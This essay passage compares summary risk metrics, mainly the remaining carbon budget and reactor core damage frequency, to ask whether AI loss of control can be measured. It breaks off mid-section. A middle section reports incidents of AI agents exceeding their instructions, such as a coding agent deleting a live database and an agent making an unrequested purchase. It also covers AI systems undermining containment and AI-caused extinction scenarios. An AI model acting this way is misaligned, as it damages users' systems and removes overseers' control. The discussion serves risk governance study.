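# Carbon budgets, core damage frequency and value-at-risk, and the lack of a comparable measure for AI loss of control

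## What a summary risk metric does

A summary risk metric is a single quantity, calculated by an agreed method, that represents the level of a risk. People can compare it with a limit and with its own past values. Climate policy uses the remaining carbon budget, which is the carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping warming below a stated level with a stated probability. Reactor safety uses core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that would damage the fuel in the core. Bank supervision uses value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio is expected, with a set probability, not to exceed over a set period. Specialists argue about all three, but regulators can write them into rules. Laws and company policies now mention the danger of losing human control over AI systems, but that risk has no agreed metric of this kind.

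Any summary risk metric leaves a lot out. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The full answer is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. If an analyst sorts the list by damage and adds up the probabilities from the worst end, the result is a curve that shows the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. They consider the whole curve to be the risk, and a single number "not a big enough concept" to convey it. For example, a metric that reports expected deaths gives the same value, one, to a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and to the certainty of one death, although few people would treat them alike.

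MacKenzie (2015), in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, advises careful decision makers to set the summary aside and work from the fuller description of the risk. He also notes a difficulty with this advice: once a measure has two or three values, it no longer provides a ranking of risks, and its users have to decide which value matters more. A single expert panel can make that decision, but a regime with hundreds of regulated firms would have to reopen the argument every time, which is the main reason for accepting one crude number.

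### The four jobs

The simplest way to regulate with a metric is to set a limit on it. A driver's chance of crashing depends on tiredness, age, speed and the state of the road, but drink-driving law sets a limit on one quantity, blood alcohol concentration. Police can enforce it with a breathalyser, without judging the driver's skill. The limit will be too strict for some people and too lax for others, but everyone knows in advance what it is.

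Some metrics also let a regime divide a limit among actors. A fisheries authority that fears the collapse of a cod stock can set the total tonnage for a season and then share it out among the boats. This works only if the shares add up to the total and a tonne landed by one boat matters about as much as a tonne landed by another. Few risk metrics meet these conditions. Blood alcohol does not, since nobody could split a national allowance of it among drivers. MacKenzie lists seven purposes that a risk index can have, including comparing risks, following them over time and recommending action, but not sharing out a limit.

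A risk metric can show progress or decline even if no limit has been set. Building firms count lost-time injuries, meaning injuries that keep a worker away for at least one full shift. *How to measure Risk?*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, gives the usual rate as the number of such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 employees work in a year. A rate of 10 means roughly one injury a year for every ten employees. Dividing by hours lets a firm compare a busy year with a slack one. The firm must keep the same definition of a lost shift, or its earlier and later figures will measure different things.

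The last use of a summary risk metric is to trigger action. A town on a river might paint a mark on its bridge and agree, in dry weather, that the council will close the low road and move people out when the water reaches it. Nobody then has to debate the mark or the response during a flood. Unlike a limit, a trigger can be crossed without anyone being at fault. A trigger is useful only if the metric moves early enough to act on. Even an accurate gauge would not help the council if it rose only after the houses had flooded.

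### Frequencies and judgements

The injury rate comes from counting, while other risk numbers come from somebody's opinion. Kaplan and Garrick call the first kind a frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the number of deaths in a given number of years of work. They call the second kind a probability, which is a measure of someone's state of knowledge. They define it using a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the degree of confidence a person has, before a blindfolded draw, that the coupon will be numbered 632 or less. If somebody then gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, the listener knows exactly how confident the speaker is, but not whether the speaker is right about the horse.

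In practice, the same figure is used both to describe the past and to predict the future. Haugen and Rausand reproduce British figures that put a construction worker's risk of death at work at 1 in 17,000 a year. As a description of the past, such a figure is the number of deaths divided by employee-years. Applying it to next year's workers requires the judgement that next year will resemble the years in the data. Haugen and Rausand use "safety performance indicator" for a measure of what has happened and "risk indicator" for one that presents our knowledge and belief about what will happen.

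The probability of an event that has never happened rests on judgement alone. Kaplan and Garrick accept this, arguing that when data are insufficient, there is nothing else one *can* use but probability. They extend the point to dangers that nobody has imagined. They answer the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete by proposing that the analyst add a category called "other" and give it a probability too, taking into account that nothing in it has happened so far.

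That may be a sound way to reason, but it gives a regulator a number that is hard to defend. Even a hostile party can check a frequency by counting again, but two honest experts who know different things will give different probabilities for a single event, and whether the event happens will not settle which of them was nearer. A firm facing a costly restriction based on such a number can hire another expert to dispute it.

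### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A regime can measure harm directly, or it can measure something that tends to come before harm. On a railway, deaths in collisions are the harm. The number of trains that pass a red signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk. Blood alcohol and tonnes of cod are also proxies, while the lost-time injury is a harm. Trains pass red signals much more often than they collide, so the rate can show a change within months when the collision record would take decades. But the proxy is useful only while the link between passing signals and collisions holds. If the railway fits brakes that stop any train a few metres past a red light, the old rate is no longer a good guide to collisions.

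A proxy can also become less reliable because people target it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this about monetary policy in 1975. Central banks had noticed that certain monetary measures moved with inflation and had adopted them as targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

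Goodhart's law is a tendency, and later work has tried to determine when it holds and how much harm it does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. For example, a building firm might pay a bonus for a low injury rate. If workers stop reporting sprains, the recorded rate improves but the site is no safer, which is the weak form. If an injured man keeps working on a scaffold to protect the figures, the site becomes more dangerous, which is the strong form.

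They prove that which form appears depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and in particular on how common very large gaps are. The measure can be treated as the goal plus a discrepancy. When large discrepancies are extremely rare, a very high score still mostly reflects the goal. When they are less rare (a "long tail" in statistics), the highest scores come mostly from the discrepancy, so selecting for high scores means selecting for error. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the earlier assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and find that the tails still matter. This is awkward for regulators, because they have the least data on the rare cases in which a proxy and the harm diverge widely.

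A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks for AI models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives three ways in which benchmark scores lose their meaning once developers aim for high scores: test items leak into the training data, developers report results selectively, and they tune models to please the raters. Safety benchmarks have a further weakness as measures of risk. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), engineers measure risk in two steps. They choose real-world indicators for what society wants to protect, then handle the uncertainty with probabilities, for instance by setting a target probability of dangerous failure. A test score alone leaves out the second step, and the paper finds it unclear how far AI safety work achieves either.

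### What would count as loss of control

All of this assumes that people agree on what they are measuring. *Foundations and choice of risk metrics* (Johansen and Rausand, 2014) describes risk metrics as "instrumental definitions of risk". The phrase fits because whoever picks the metric also decides what the regime will treat as the danger. That decision is still open for AI loss of control.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries sought to agree on priorities for AI safety research. It defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. People may cede control passively, or AI systems may actively undermine the measures meant to contain them. If an AI agent ignores an instruction and its operator then switches it off, the agent was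 temporarily out of control, but the episode does not count because the operator had a clear way to regain control.

Other definitions lack that condition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), the Loss of Control Playbook of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares several of them using real incidents. In one, a coding agent wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and on a literal reading both incidents qualify. The database incident does not qualify under the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which is nearly the same as Singapore's, and by the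 same reasoning neither does the purchase. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU code is meant to be read literally, because it classes loss of control as a systemic risk with significant impact on the European market. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) have since proposed another account of the concept in *Reframing AI loss of control*.

The Playbook distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

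To draw the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 had an outcome concrete enough to estimate its economic cost. Eight of the 12 were Bounded, four were Strict (all extinction), and none was a Deviation. They placed the scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic cost as the proxy for both. The scenarios rarely had enough detail to estimate a separate cost for persistence, so each one got the same dollar estimate on both axes.

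That number runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, with 100 at \$550 trillion. The formula is 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). A score of 80 corresponds to about \$624 billion and a score of 40 to less than \$1 million, so 80 is far more than twice as bad as 40. MacKenzie recommends checking any index for this problem. The scale is fine for sorting stories into groups, which is all Stix and colleagues want it for. They don't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

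Stix and colleagues set the boundary between Deviation and Bounded at about \$1.4 billion. They adjusted for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached \$1 billion. The same assessment used \$100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure. If they had used the lower figure, an AI accident costing \$500 million would move from Deviation to Bounded. They say that none of the boundaries is exact.

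Which degree of loss of control a metric measures matters more than exactly where the lines between degrees are drawn. Deviations happen already, so an agency could count them and report a frequency. But it would not know whether a year with many wiped databases makes more serious events more likely, a question that applies to every proxy. If the agency chose Bounded loss of control instead, its record would have been empty in 2025, when Stix and colleagues knew of no real event on that scale. An empty record is consistent with either a very small risk or a large one that has only just arisen. Strict loss of control could never enter the record, because in the case of extinction nobody would be left to keep it, so any number for it has to be a judgement.

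Some of what people fear is not on the scale. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because its outcome is so uncertain, and this would seem to exclude much of the passive route in the Singapore definition, where people hand over control bit by bit. They also call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost. A loss like that would be hard to include in a count of events, because each event needs a date.

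There is still demand for a number. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) attributes the success of carbon trading to regulators having found something measurable to regulate, and says AI governance is where climate policy was before that. The comparison assumes that AI has a counterpart to the tonne of carbon dioxide. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this: climate scientists have defined observables, such as temperature and sea level, and have physical models for most of them, whereas it is still unclear what an adverse AI event would look like or how to estimate the damage. A metric could still be useful without doing all four jobs. Blood alcohol is used to set a limit, though that limit can't be divided among drivers, and an injury rate can show a trend even when no limit has been set. The question for loss of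 control is whether any quantity could do even one of the four jobs.

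## The remaining carbon budget

Scientists express the remaining carbon budget in billions of tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of carbon dioxide (CO2). The best-known version is for 1.5 °C of warming, the stricter of the two temperature limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the world could emit 130 Gt of CO2 from the start of 2026 and still have a 50% chance of staying below that limit. The world emits about 42 Gt a year.

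Forster and his co-authors, more than 70 climate scientists, recalculate the figure every year. They follow the method of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC publishes its own full reports only every six to eight years.

### Why warming follows total emissions

A single running total of emissions makes sense only if warming depends on the total CO2 people have emitted and hardly at all on when they emitted it. Lahn (2020), in *Changing climate change*, a history of the carbon budget concept, explains why this is approximately true. CO2 traps heat by absorbing radiation at particular wavelengths. As it builds up, less of that radiation is left to absorb, so each extra tonne in the air adds a little less warming than the one before. The ocean has the opposite effect because it absorbs a smaller share of emissions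 as it warms and its carbon content rises, which leaves more of each new tonne in the air. The two effects roughly cancel, so warming rises almost linearly with total emissions. No deeper principle requires them to cancel, and Lahn quotes researchers who attribute it to chance.

The transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) is the slope of the line relating warming to cumulative CO2 emissions. Its central estimate is 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt of CO2. A tonne of CO2 causes about the same warming whether it was emitted in 1960 or will be emitted next year, and whether it comes from a steelworks or a car.

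### The 2026 calculation

The estimate needs four inputs besides TCRE. The largest is the warming people have already caused, which Forster and colleagues put at 1.24 °C above 1850–1900. They average over 2016–2025 and remove natural swings, because a budget based on single years could fall to zero after a hot year and become positive again after a cool one. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), the same project's briefing for policymakers, gives 1.52 °C for 2024, when a strong El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific) raised the temperature, and 1.39 °C for 2025.

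Some warming may continue after emissions stop, because the ocean warms more slowly than the air. The ocean also keeps absorbing CO2, which has the opposite effect, and the central calculation makes no deduction for warming after emissions stop. Forster and colleagues allow 0.10 °C for the future contribution of methane, nitrous oxide and other pollutants. The last input is a 7 Gt deduction for Earth-system feedbacks that the other terms leave out, such as carbon from thawing permafrost.

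The sum then runs as follows:

- Warming still available for CO2: 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C
- The same in tonnes: 0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 Gt
- After deducting past emissions and feedbacks: 360 − 213 − 7 = 140 Gt

The 213 Gt is what the world has emitted since the start of 2021. The 360 Gt counts from that date because a ten-year average represents the middle of the decade.

The published figure is 130 Gt, not 140, and rounding could explain the difference. Forster and colleagues print their inputs to two decimal places, and a change of 0.005 °C changes the budget by 11 Gt. If the remaining warming were 0.157 °C, for example, the calculation would give 129 Gt, which becomes 130 because they round all the budgets to the nearest 10 Gt.

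They also publish budgets for other limits and other likelihoods:

| Chance of staying below the limit | 10% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C (Gt) | 480 | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.7 °C (Gt) | 1,210 | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
| 2 °C (Gt) | 2,300 | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

The columns differ because nobody knows TCRE exactly, and each column's budget implies a different value for it. The 83% column's budget of 30 Gt from 2026 is equivalent to 250 Gt from the start of 2021, and 0.16 °C of warming over 250 Gt implies a TCRE of about 0.64 °C per 1000 Gt. So a government that wants an 83% chance at 1.5 °C has to plan as if each tonne warmed the planet some 40% more than the central estimate. Choosing a column means choosing how much risk to accept, and no measurement can settle that. The 50% column gets most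 of the publicity, although few people would accept a 50% chance of failure if their own safety were at stake.

### What the number does

If every tonne of CO2 adds warming, the temperature stops rising only when net CO2 emissions reach zero, whatever limit governments have chosen. This is the most important consequence of the straight line, and it changed how officials saw the problem. Lahn describes the IPCC's 2007 report as organised around stabilising the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, which left economists to work out an optimal level of continuing emissions. The IPCC gave the budget a central place in its next report, in 2013–14, and the Paris Agreement then adopted the aim of balancing emissions with removals in the second half of the century.

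The budget also gives a deadline. At 42 Gt a year, the 130 Gt left for 1.5 °C would last a little over three years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, it would last twice as long, until early 2032, because average emissions would be half the starting rate. The same calculation gives about 2049 for 1.7 °C, with a budget of 500 Gt, and about 2076 for 2 °C. Anyone can check these dates by hand, which helps to explain the budget's popularity with campaigners.

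Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5 °C around 2030 at the current rate, about a year after the carbon budget runs out. They attribute the gap to gases other than CO2 and to uncertainty about delayed warming.

Because the budget is in tonnes, it can be compared directly with the carbon in fossil fuels. The IPCC's 2014 synthesis report did this in a table that Lahn reproduces. The bottom row estimated the carbon in available fossil fuels at many times the budgets for 1.5 °C and 2 °C. The scientists were surprised that governments approved the row, and some speculated that Saudi Arabia's delegates hadn't been paying attention. The comparison became the main argument for leaving coal and oil in the ground. The American campaigner Bill McKibben had named his organisation, 350.org, after a concentration of CO2 in the air, but by 2012 he was campaigning on the budget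 instead.

### Revisions

The estimated carbon budget doesn't always shrink after a year of emissions. *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* reported that the 2025 edition of the same annual exercise gave 130 Gt, counted from the beginning of 2025. The world then emitted about 42 Gt, and the estimate a year later was again 130 Gt.

Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, a public dashboard for the data, explains that estimated human-caused warming had risen by less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. This was partly because a new version of a global temperature record slightly lowered the estimates of past warming. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, a year of the world's emissions causes about 0.02 °C of warming, so a correction of that size can offset the year's effect on the budget. The change in the budget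 therefore doesn't show whether 2025 was a good or a bad year for the climate, which has to be judged from the emissions.

Over a longer period, though, revisions have lowered the estimate. The IPCC's figure was 500 Gt from the start of 2020, which is 370 Gt more than the 2026 figure. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 Gt of the fall, roughly two thirds, to emissions in the meantime. Another 100 Gt or so comes from better models of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight and hide some of the warming. The newer models give these particles a larger effect, so cleaning up the air will expose more warming than the IPCC had allowed for. A newer set of emission scenarios lowered the estimate by about 10 Gt, and higher recent warming lowered it by a few tens of Gt more.

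Earlier changes were bigger. Scientific American reported that a September 2017 paper in *Nature Geoscience* put the budget for 1.5 °C at about 700 Gt, whereas some previous studies had given 200 to 400 Gt. The early figures for 1.5 °C were poorly supported. According to Lahn, scientists had hardly studied that limit when some developing countries asked for it during the drafting of the 2014 report. The report's authors then derived the numbers from models designed for higher targets, and included them because they feared those countries would otherwise block the whole table.

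Even in the same year, two careful groups can disagree by a year's emissions. The Global Carbon Project, an international team that compiles the world's CO2 accounts, gave 170 Gt for a 50% chance at 1.5 °C in its previous edition, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published that November, lowered this to 150 Gt. Zeke Hausfather and Pierre Friedlingstein, who presented the 150 Gt figure in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), also co-authored the paper that gives 130 Gt, so the difference does not reflect a feud. Past emissions are also estimates, and Hausfather and Friedlingstein write that the new edition raises those from fossil sources by around 0.3 Gt a year, largely because cement seems to reabsorb less CO2 than the team had thought.

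### What the likelihoods leave out

The 50% chance covers only the uncertainty in TCRE, as Forster and colleagues state. The other inputs enter the headline calculation as if they were exact, so the 50% holds only if those inputs are right.

The allowance for other gases is the clearest example. It assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. The first two cuts reduce warming, and the third increases it by removing reflective particles. These are the median values in scenarios where the world reaches net zero CO2, and governments may not achieve them. Across the scenarios, the budget can be about 200 Gt higher or lower depending on how far they succeed, which is more than the entire 130 Gt. The published budget therefore depends on how farmers and power companies behave for the next quarter of a century.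 A climate scientist who worked on the IPCC report told Lahn that the budget needed "no assumptions on scenarios, no economics, no optimization, nothing", which is a fair description of the straight-line relationship between CO2 and warming, but not of the published budget.

Past warming is uncertain too. Forster and colleagues give a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C around their estimate of 1.24 °C. Using the lower end in the same calculation, with nothing else changed, gives a budget of about 670 Gt. With the upper end, the world has already exceeded the budget by more than 400 Gt. The ends of the range are less likely than the middle, and a proper analysis would vary all the inputs together, but these results show how much the table's figures depend on the estimate of past warming.

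When Forster and colleagues include more of the uncertainties, some of the budgets for low limits and high likelihoods turn negative. A negative budget means the world is already committed to passing the limit unless it removes CO2 from the air. The table in the main paper has no negative entries.

### Dividing what is left

A tonne of CO2 has about the same warming effect wherever it is emitted, so a global budget can in principle be split into national ones. Governments noticed this early. When they met in September 2013 to approve the summary of the IPCC's science report line by line, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among those that opposed the passage on cumulative emissions, which Lahn reports was the last part to be agreed. One of their objections was scientific, that a chart of CO2 alone ignored the other gases. Journalists at the time also reported concern about how to allocate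 the remaining budget fairly.

A country's share of the remaining budget depends on the rule used to divide it. China produces 32% of global fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. If it received the same share of the 130 Gt, it would have about 42 Gt. If the budget were divided equally per person, China, with roughly 17% of the world's population, would have about 22 Gt, which it would use up in less than two years at its current rate. A rule that also counted past emissions would be more favorable to China and could leave some of the older industrial countries with nothing. There are respectable arguments for all three rules, and we can't choose between them by improving climate models.

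German advisers have worked more than most on how to divide the carbon budget among states. *Solving the climate dilemma*, by the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), is largely about this question. *Foundations of carbon budgets* (2024), a background paper from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, treats the shares as a matter of fairness. States have not agreed on a division. Under the Paris Agreement, each state chooses its own target, and nobody checks in advance that the targets add up to the budget.

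Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used a national share of the carbon budget in an order of 24 March 2021, which ruled on complaints against the country's 2019 climate law, several of them from young people. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, which advises the government, had taken an IPCC budget for a 67% chance of staying below 1.75 °C and given Germany a share according to its population. This came to 6.7 Gt from 2020. The judges found that the emissions permitted up to 2030 would use up most of it, but they considered the estimate too uncertain to justify striking down the 2030 target. They still held the law partly unconstitutional, because it lacked adequate rules for the years after 2030 and so pushed the heaviest cuts, and the resulting loss of freedom, onto people later on. Within months the German parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% to a 65% cut on 1990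 levels and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

The budget had legal force in Germany only as evidence. The judges relied on it to show that the order of magnitude was wrong, a conclusion it could support, but refused to treat 6.7 Gt as a strict limit that the state had either exceeded or stayed within.

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to set "carbon budgets", each of which caps the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. These differ from the remaining carbon budget because they cover other gases as well as CO2, and because ministers choose them, with Parliament's approval, after weighing costs and technology along with the science. A revised estimate of TCRE would not by itself change the legal cap.

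### Overshoot

The carbon budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C is due to run out around 2029. The budget for an 83% chance was 30 Gt of CO2 at the start of 2026, less than one year's emissions, and Climate Change Tracker expects it to run out during 2026. Exhausting a budget does not itself force any factory to close. The usual answer to an exhausted budget is overshoot, in which the world exceeds the limit for a time and then brings the temperature back down by removing more CO2 than it emits.

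If adding 1,000 Gt of CO2 causes 0.45 °C of warming, then removing 1,000 Gt should undo it, so emissions beyond the budget could in principle be offset later. Forster and colleagues think this symmetry probably holds for small excesses, but some model studies find that it holds less well for large ones. Warming may also do damage that later cooling doesn't repair.

Once the world has reached net zero, lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C would take about 220 Gt of net CO2 removal, more than five years of current emissions. Each year, the newer removal methods, which exclude planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. At that rate, they would take about 100,000 years to lower the temperature by 0.1 °C, though the industry will presumably grow. New forests remove much more, but they currently offset only about half of the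 emissions from permanent deforestation.

Official planning already assumes that warming will exceed 1.5 °C and then return to it. According to stol.it's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen trotz Rückgang beim Öl*, the UN's latest Emissions Gap Report calculates that returning to 1.5 °C by the end of the century would require greenhouse gas emissions to be 18% below their 2025 level by 2030 and 45% below by 2035. If countries carried out their plans in full, emissions would fall by at most 8% by 2030 and 15% by 2035.

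The climate scientist Ken Caldeira expected something like this. He had helped establish the link between warming and total emissions, but he rejected the word "budget". Lahn quotes his warning that calling some emissions allowable would encourage policymakers to "let the guys down the road deal with it". A limit is weak if policymakers can exceed it now and make up for it later, particularly when they will have left office by then.

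### Whether net zero is a better target

Some critics would drop the carbon budget from policymaking and keep only its main implication, that emissions must reach net zero. Geden (2016), in *An actionable climate target*, argued that governments should focus less on temperature limits and more on net zero emissions, as the target with the greatest potential to guide policy. In a commentary published after the large revision of 2017 unexpectedly extended the budget, he argued that climate scientists misunderstood how much the number mattered for cutting emissions, according to University of Hamburg's *CGG visiting researcher Dr. Oliver Geden publishes commentary in Nature Geoscience* (2018). Glen Peters, of the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO, published a similar criticism on the same day. Axios' *Rethinking the carbon budget message* (2018) sums up both pieces as arguing that the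 details had become too complicated for the budget to be useful in actual policymaking.

The main argument for net zero, which Quartz's *What is a carbon budget* sets out with Geden's help, is that individual countries, companies and cities can act on it. Each can choose its own date for reaching zero, perhaps a later one for a poor country, without first agreeing on shares of the budget. A steelmaker can tell whether its own emissions are zero, but not whether it has kept within the world's 130 Gt. People also learn to ignore a deadline that keeps moving back, and Geden thinks scientists have given politicians false hope by announcing for 30 years that it is five minutes to midnight.

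A target date for reaching zero doesn't limit how much is emitted before then. If the world cuts its annual emissions steadily from 42 Gt to zero over 25 years, it emits 525 Gt in total. If it holds emissions at 42 Gt for 20 years and then cuts them steadily to zero in the last five, it meets the same target but emits 945 Gt, and the planet ends up nearly 0.2 °C warmer. Lahn shows that this problem was one of the original reasons for carbon budgets. Scientists who calculated budgets for the British policy debate in 2008 complained that long-term targets dominated policy, with no regard for what countries emitted before reaching them.

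The budget's defenders accept that it is uncertain. *Opportunities and challenges in using remaining carbon budgets to guide climate policy* acknowledges that estimates vary considerably between studies, and asks scientists to make their calculations traceable so that users can see which assumptions explain a change. It also points out that people know emissions have to reach net zero because the budget is finite. In that sense, Geden's preferred target of net zero comes from the budget. Peters is now a co-author of the annual update.

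Energi og Klima's *Beyond carbon budgets* observes that the uncertainties matter more as the budget for 1.5 °C shrinks, while for a limit as high as 5 °C they would be small compared with the total. The same is true within the range that governments care about. An error of 200 Gt is about a fifth of the 1,050 Gt budget for 2 °C, which is tolerable for planning, but it is larger than the whole budget for 1.5 °C. The budget has therefore become less reliable as the limit has come closer.

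## Core damage frequency in reactor safety

Climate scientists can work from a long record of emissions and temperatures, but reactor engineers have very few accidents to study. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five commercial power reactors that have suffered major core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Almost every plant has therefore had no such accident, so regulators can't use accident counts to tell which plants are more dangerous.

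Engineers calculate core damage frequency (CDF) using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the frequencies of smaller events, such as power cuts, with the failure rates of the equipment meant to deal with them. Many of these smaller events have happened often enough that engineers can estimate their frequencies by counting them.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show that serious accidents were unlikely. In 1957 it had published alarming estimates of the consequences of a worst-case accident, but it had no credible estimate of the probability. When it updated the estimates in 1965, the consequences were worse because reactors had become larger. It then hired a contractor, which estimated the probability of a catastrophe at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would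 run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

Officials saw that these figures were useless and withheld the update, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They attributed the error to accidents in which several things fail for the same reason. When Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see the update in 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission refused but agreed to carry out a new study.

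Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years and cost about \$4 million. The NRC had taken over as regulator by the time it was finished. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a melt somewhere in the United States would be 1 in 200 a year. This was higher than experts had expected, but the study also found that most melts would do little harm outside the plant.

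The executive summary presented the results as reassuring. It put the chance of an accident at 100 reactors killing 1,000 people at one in a million a year, the same as the chance of a meteorite hitting an American population centre and killing that many. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. But poker odds can be calculated from the cards in the pack, while Rasmussen's team had to work from limited data on an accident that had never happened at a plant of this type.

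After Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The panel's 1978 report praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, quotes the panel's complaint about the executive summary's "soothing tones". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against using absolute values of risk uncritically.

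Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. Control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, and the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed.

Before the 1975 study, engineers had focused much of their safety work on the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks mattered more. The study did not include the sequence of failures at Three Mile Island, as Bartel points out, and the plant's design differed from the two the team had analysed. But the study had identified the kind of accident that occurred, and the official inquiries called for more use of PRA. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the data and methods allowed, alongside its older engineering rules.

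### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, called the initiating event, and follows what could happen next. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000), a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, includes one for a small broken pipe. The first question is whether the reactor shuts down. If it does, the next is whether the high-pressure pumps can replace the escaping water. The answers form branching paths, each ending with the core either safe or damaged. The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each answer along the way. The CDF is the sum of the frequencies of all paths that end in damage, across all initiating events.

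The probabilities in an event tree come from fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. A cooling system might fail if its pump fails or its valve sticks, while a pair of pumps fails only if both do. Engineers keep tracing causes until they reach events they have records of, such as a valve not opening or a technician leaving a switch in the wrong position. From those records, they can estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if it never has.

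Suppose that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. It has two diesel generators to run the cooling pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the core is damaged only when both generators fail, and the failures are unrelated, the CDF is:

- 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year

But the generators may share a fuel supply, or the same technician may have serviced both of them wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that also disables the other one, both fail together 1 time in 1,000, and this alone gives:

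- 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year

Unrelated failures add a little less than 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 1.1 in 10,000. This is roughly ten times worse than the figure for unrelated failures alone, although neither generator has become less reliable. A third generator of the same kind would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too, but it would appear to cut the CDF a hundredfold if failures were assumed to be unrelated.

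Assessments of real plants are very large. Wheatley and colleagues describe one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland with more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees, 350 groups of components that might fail from a common cause, and over 10,000 pages of documentation. They complain that only highly specialised experts can attempt to understand models like this, even though the resulting number is meant to make risk easier to discuss.

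A Level 1 assessment estimates CDF. Level 2 estimates how often radioactive material would escape from the building, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people and the environment. Analysts rarely carry out Level 3, so a plant's CDF usually comes without an estimate of how many people an accident would hurt.

### How the NRC uses the number

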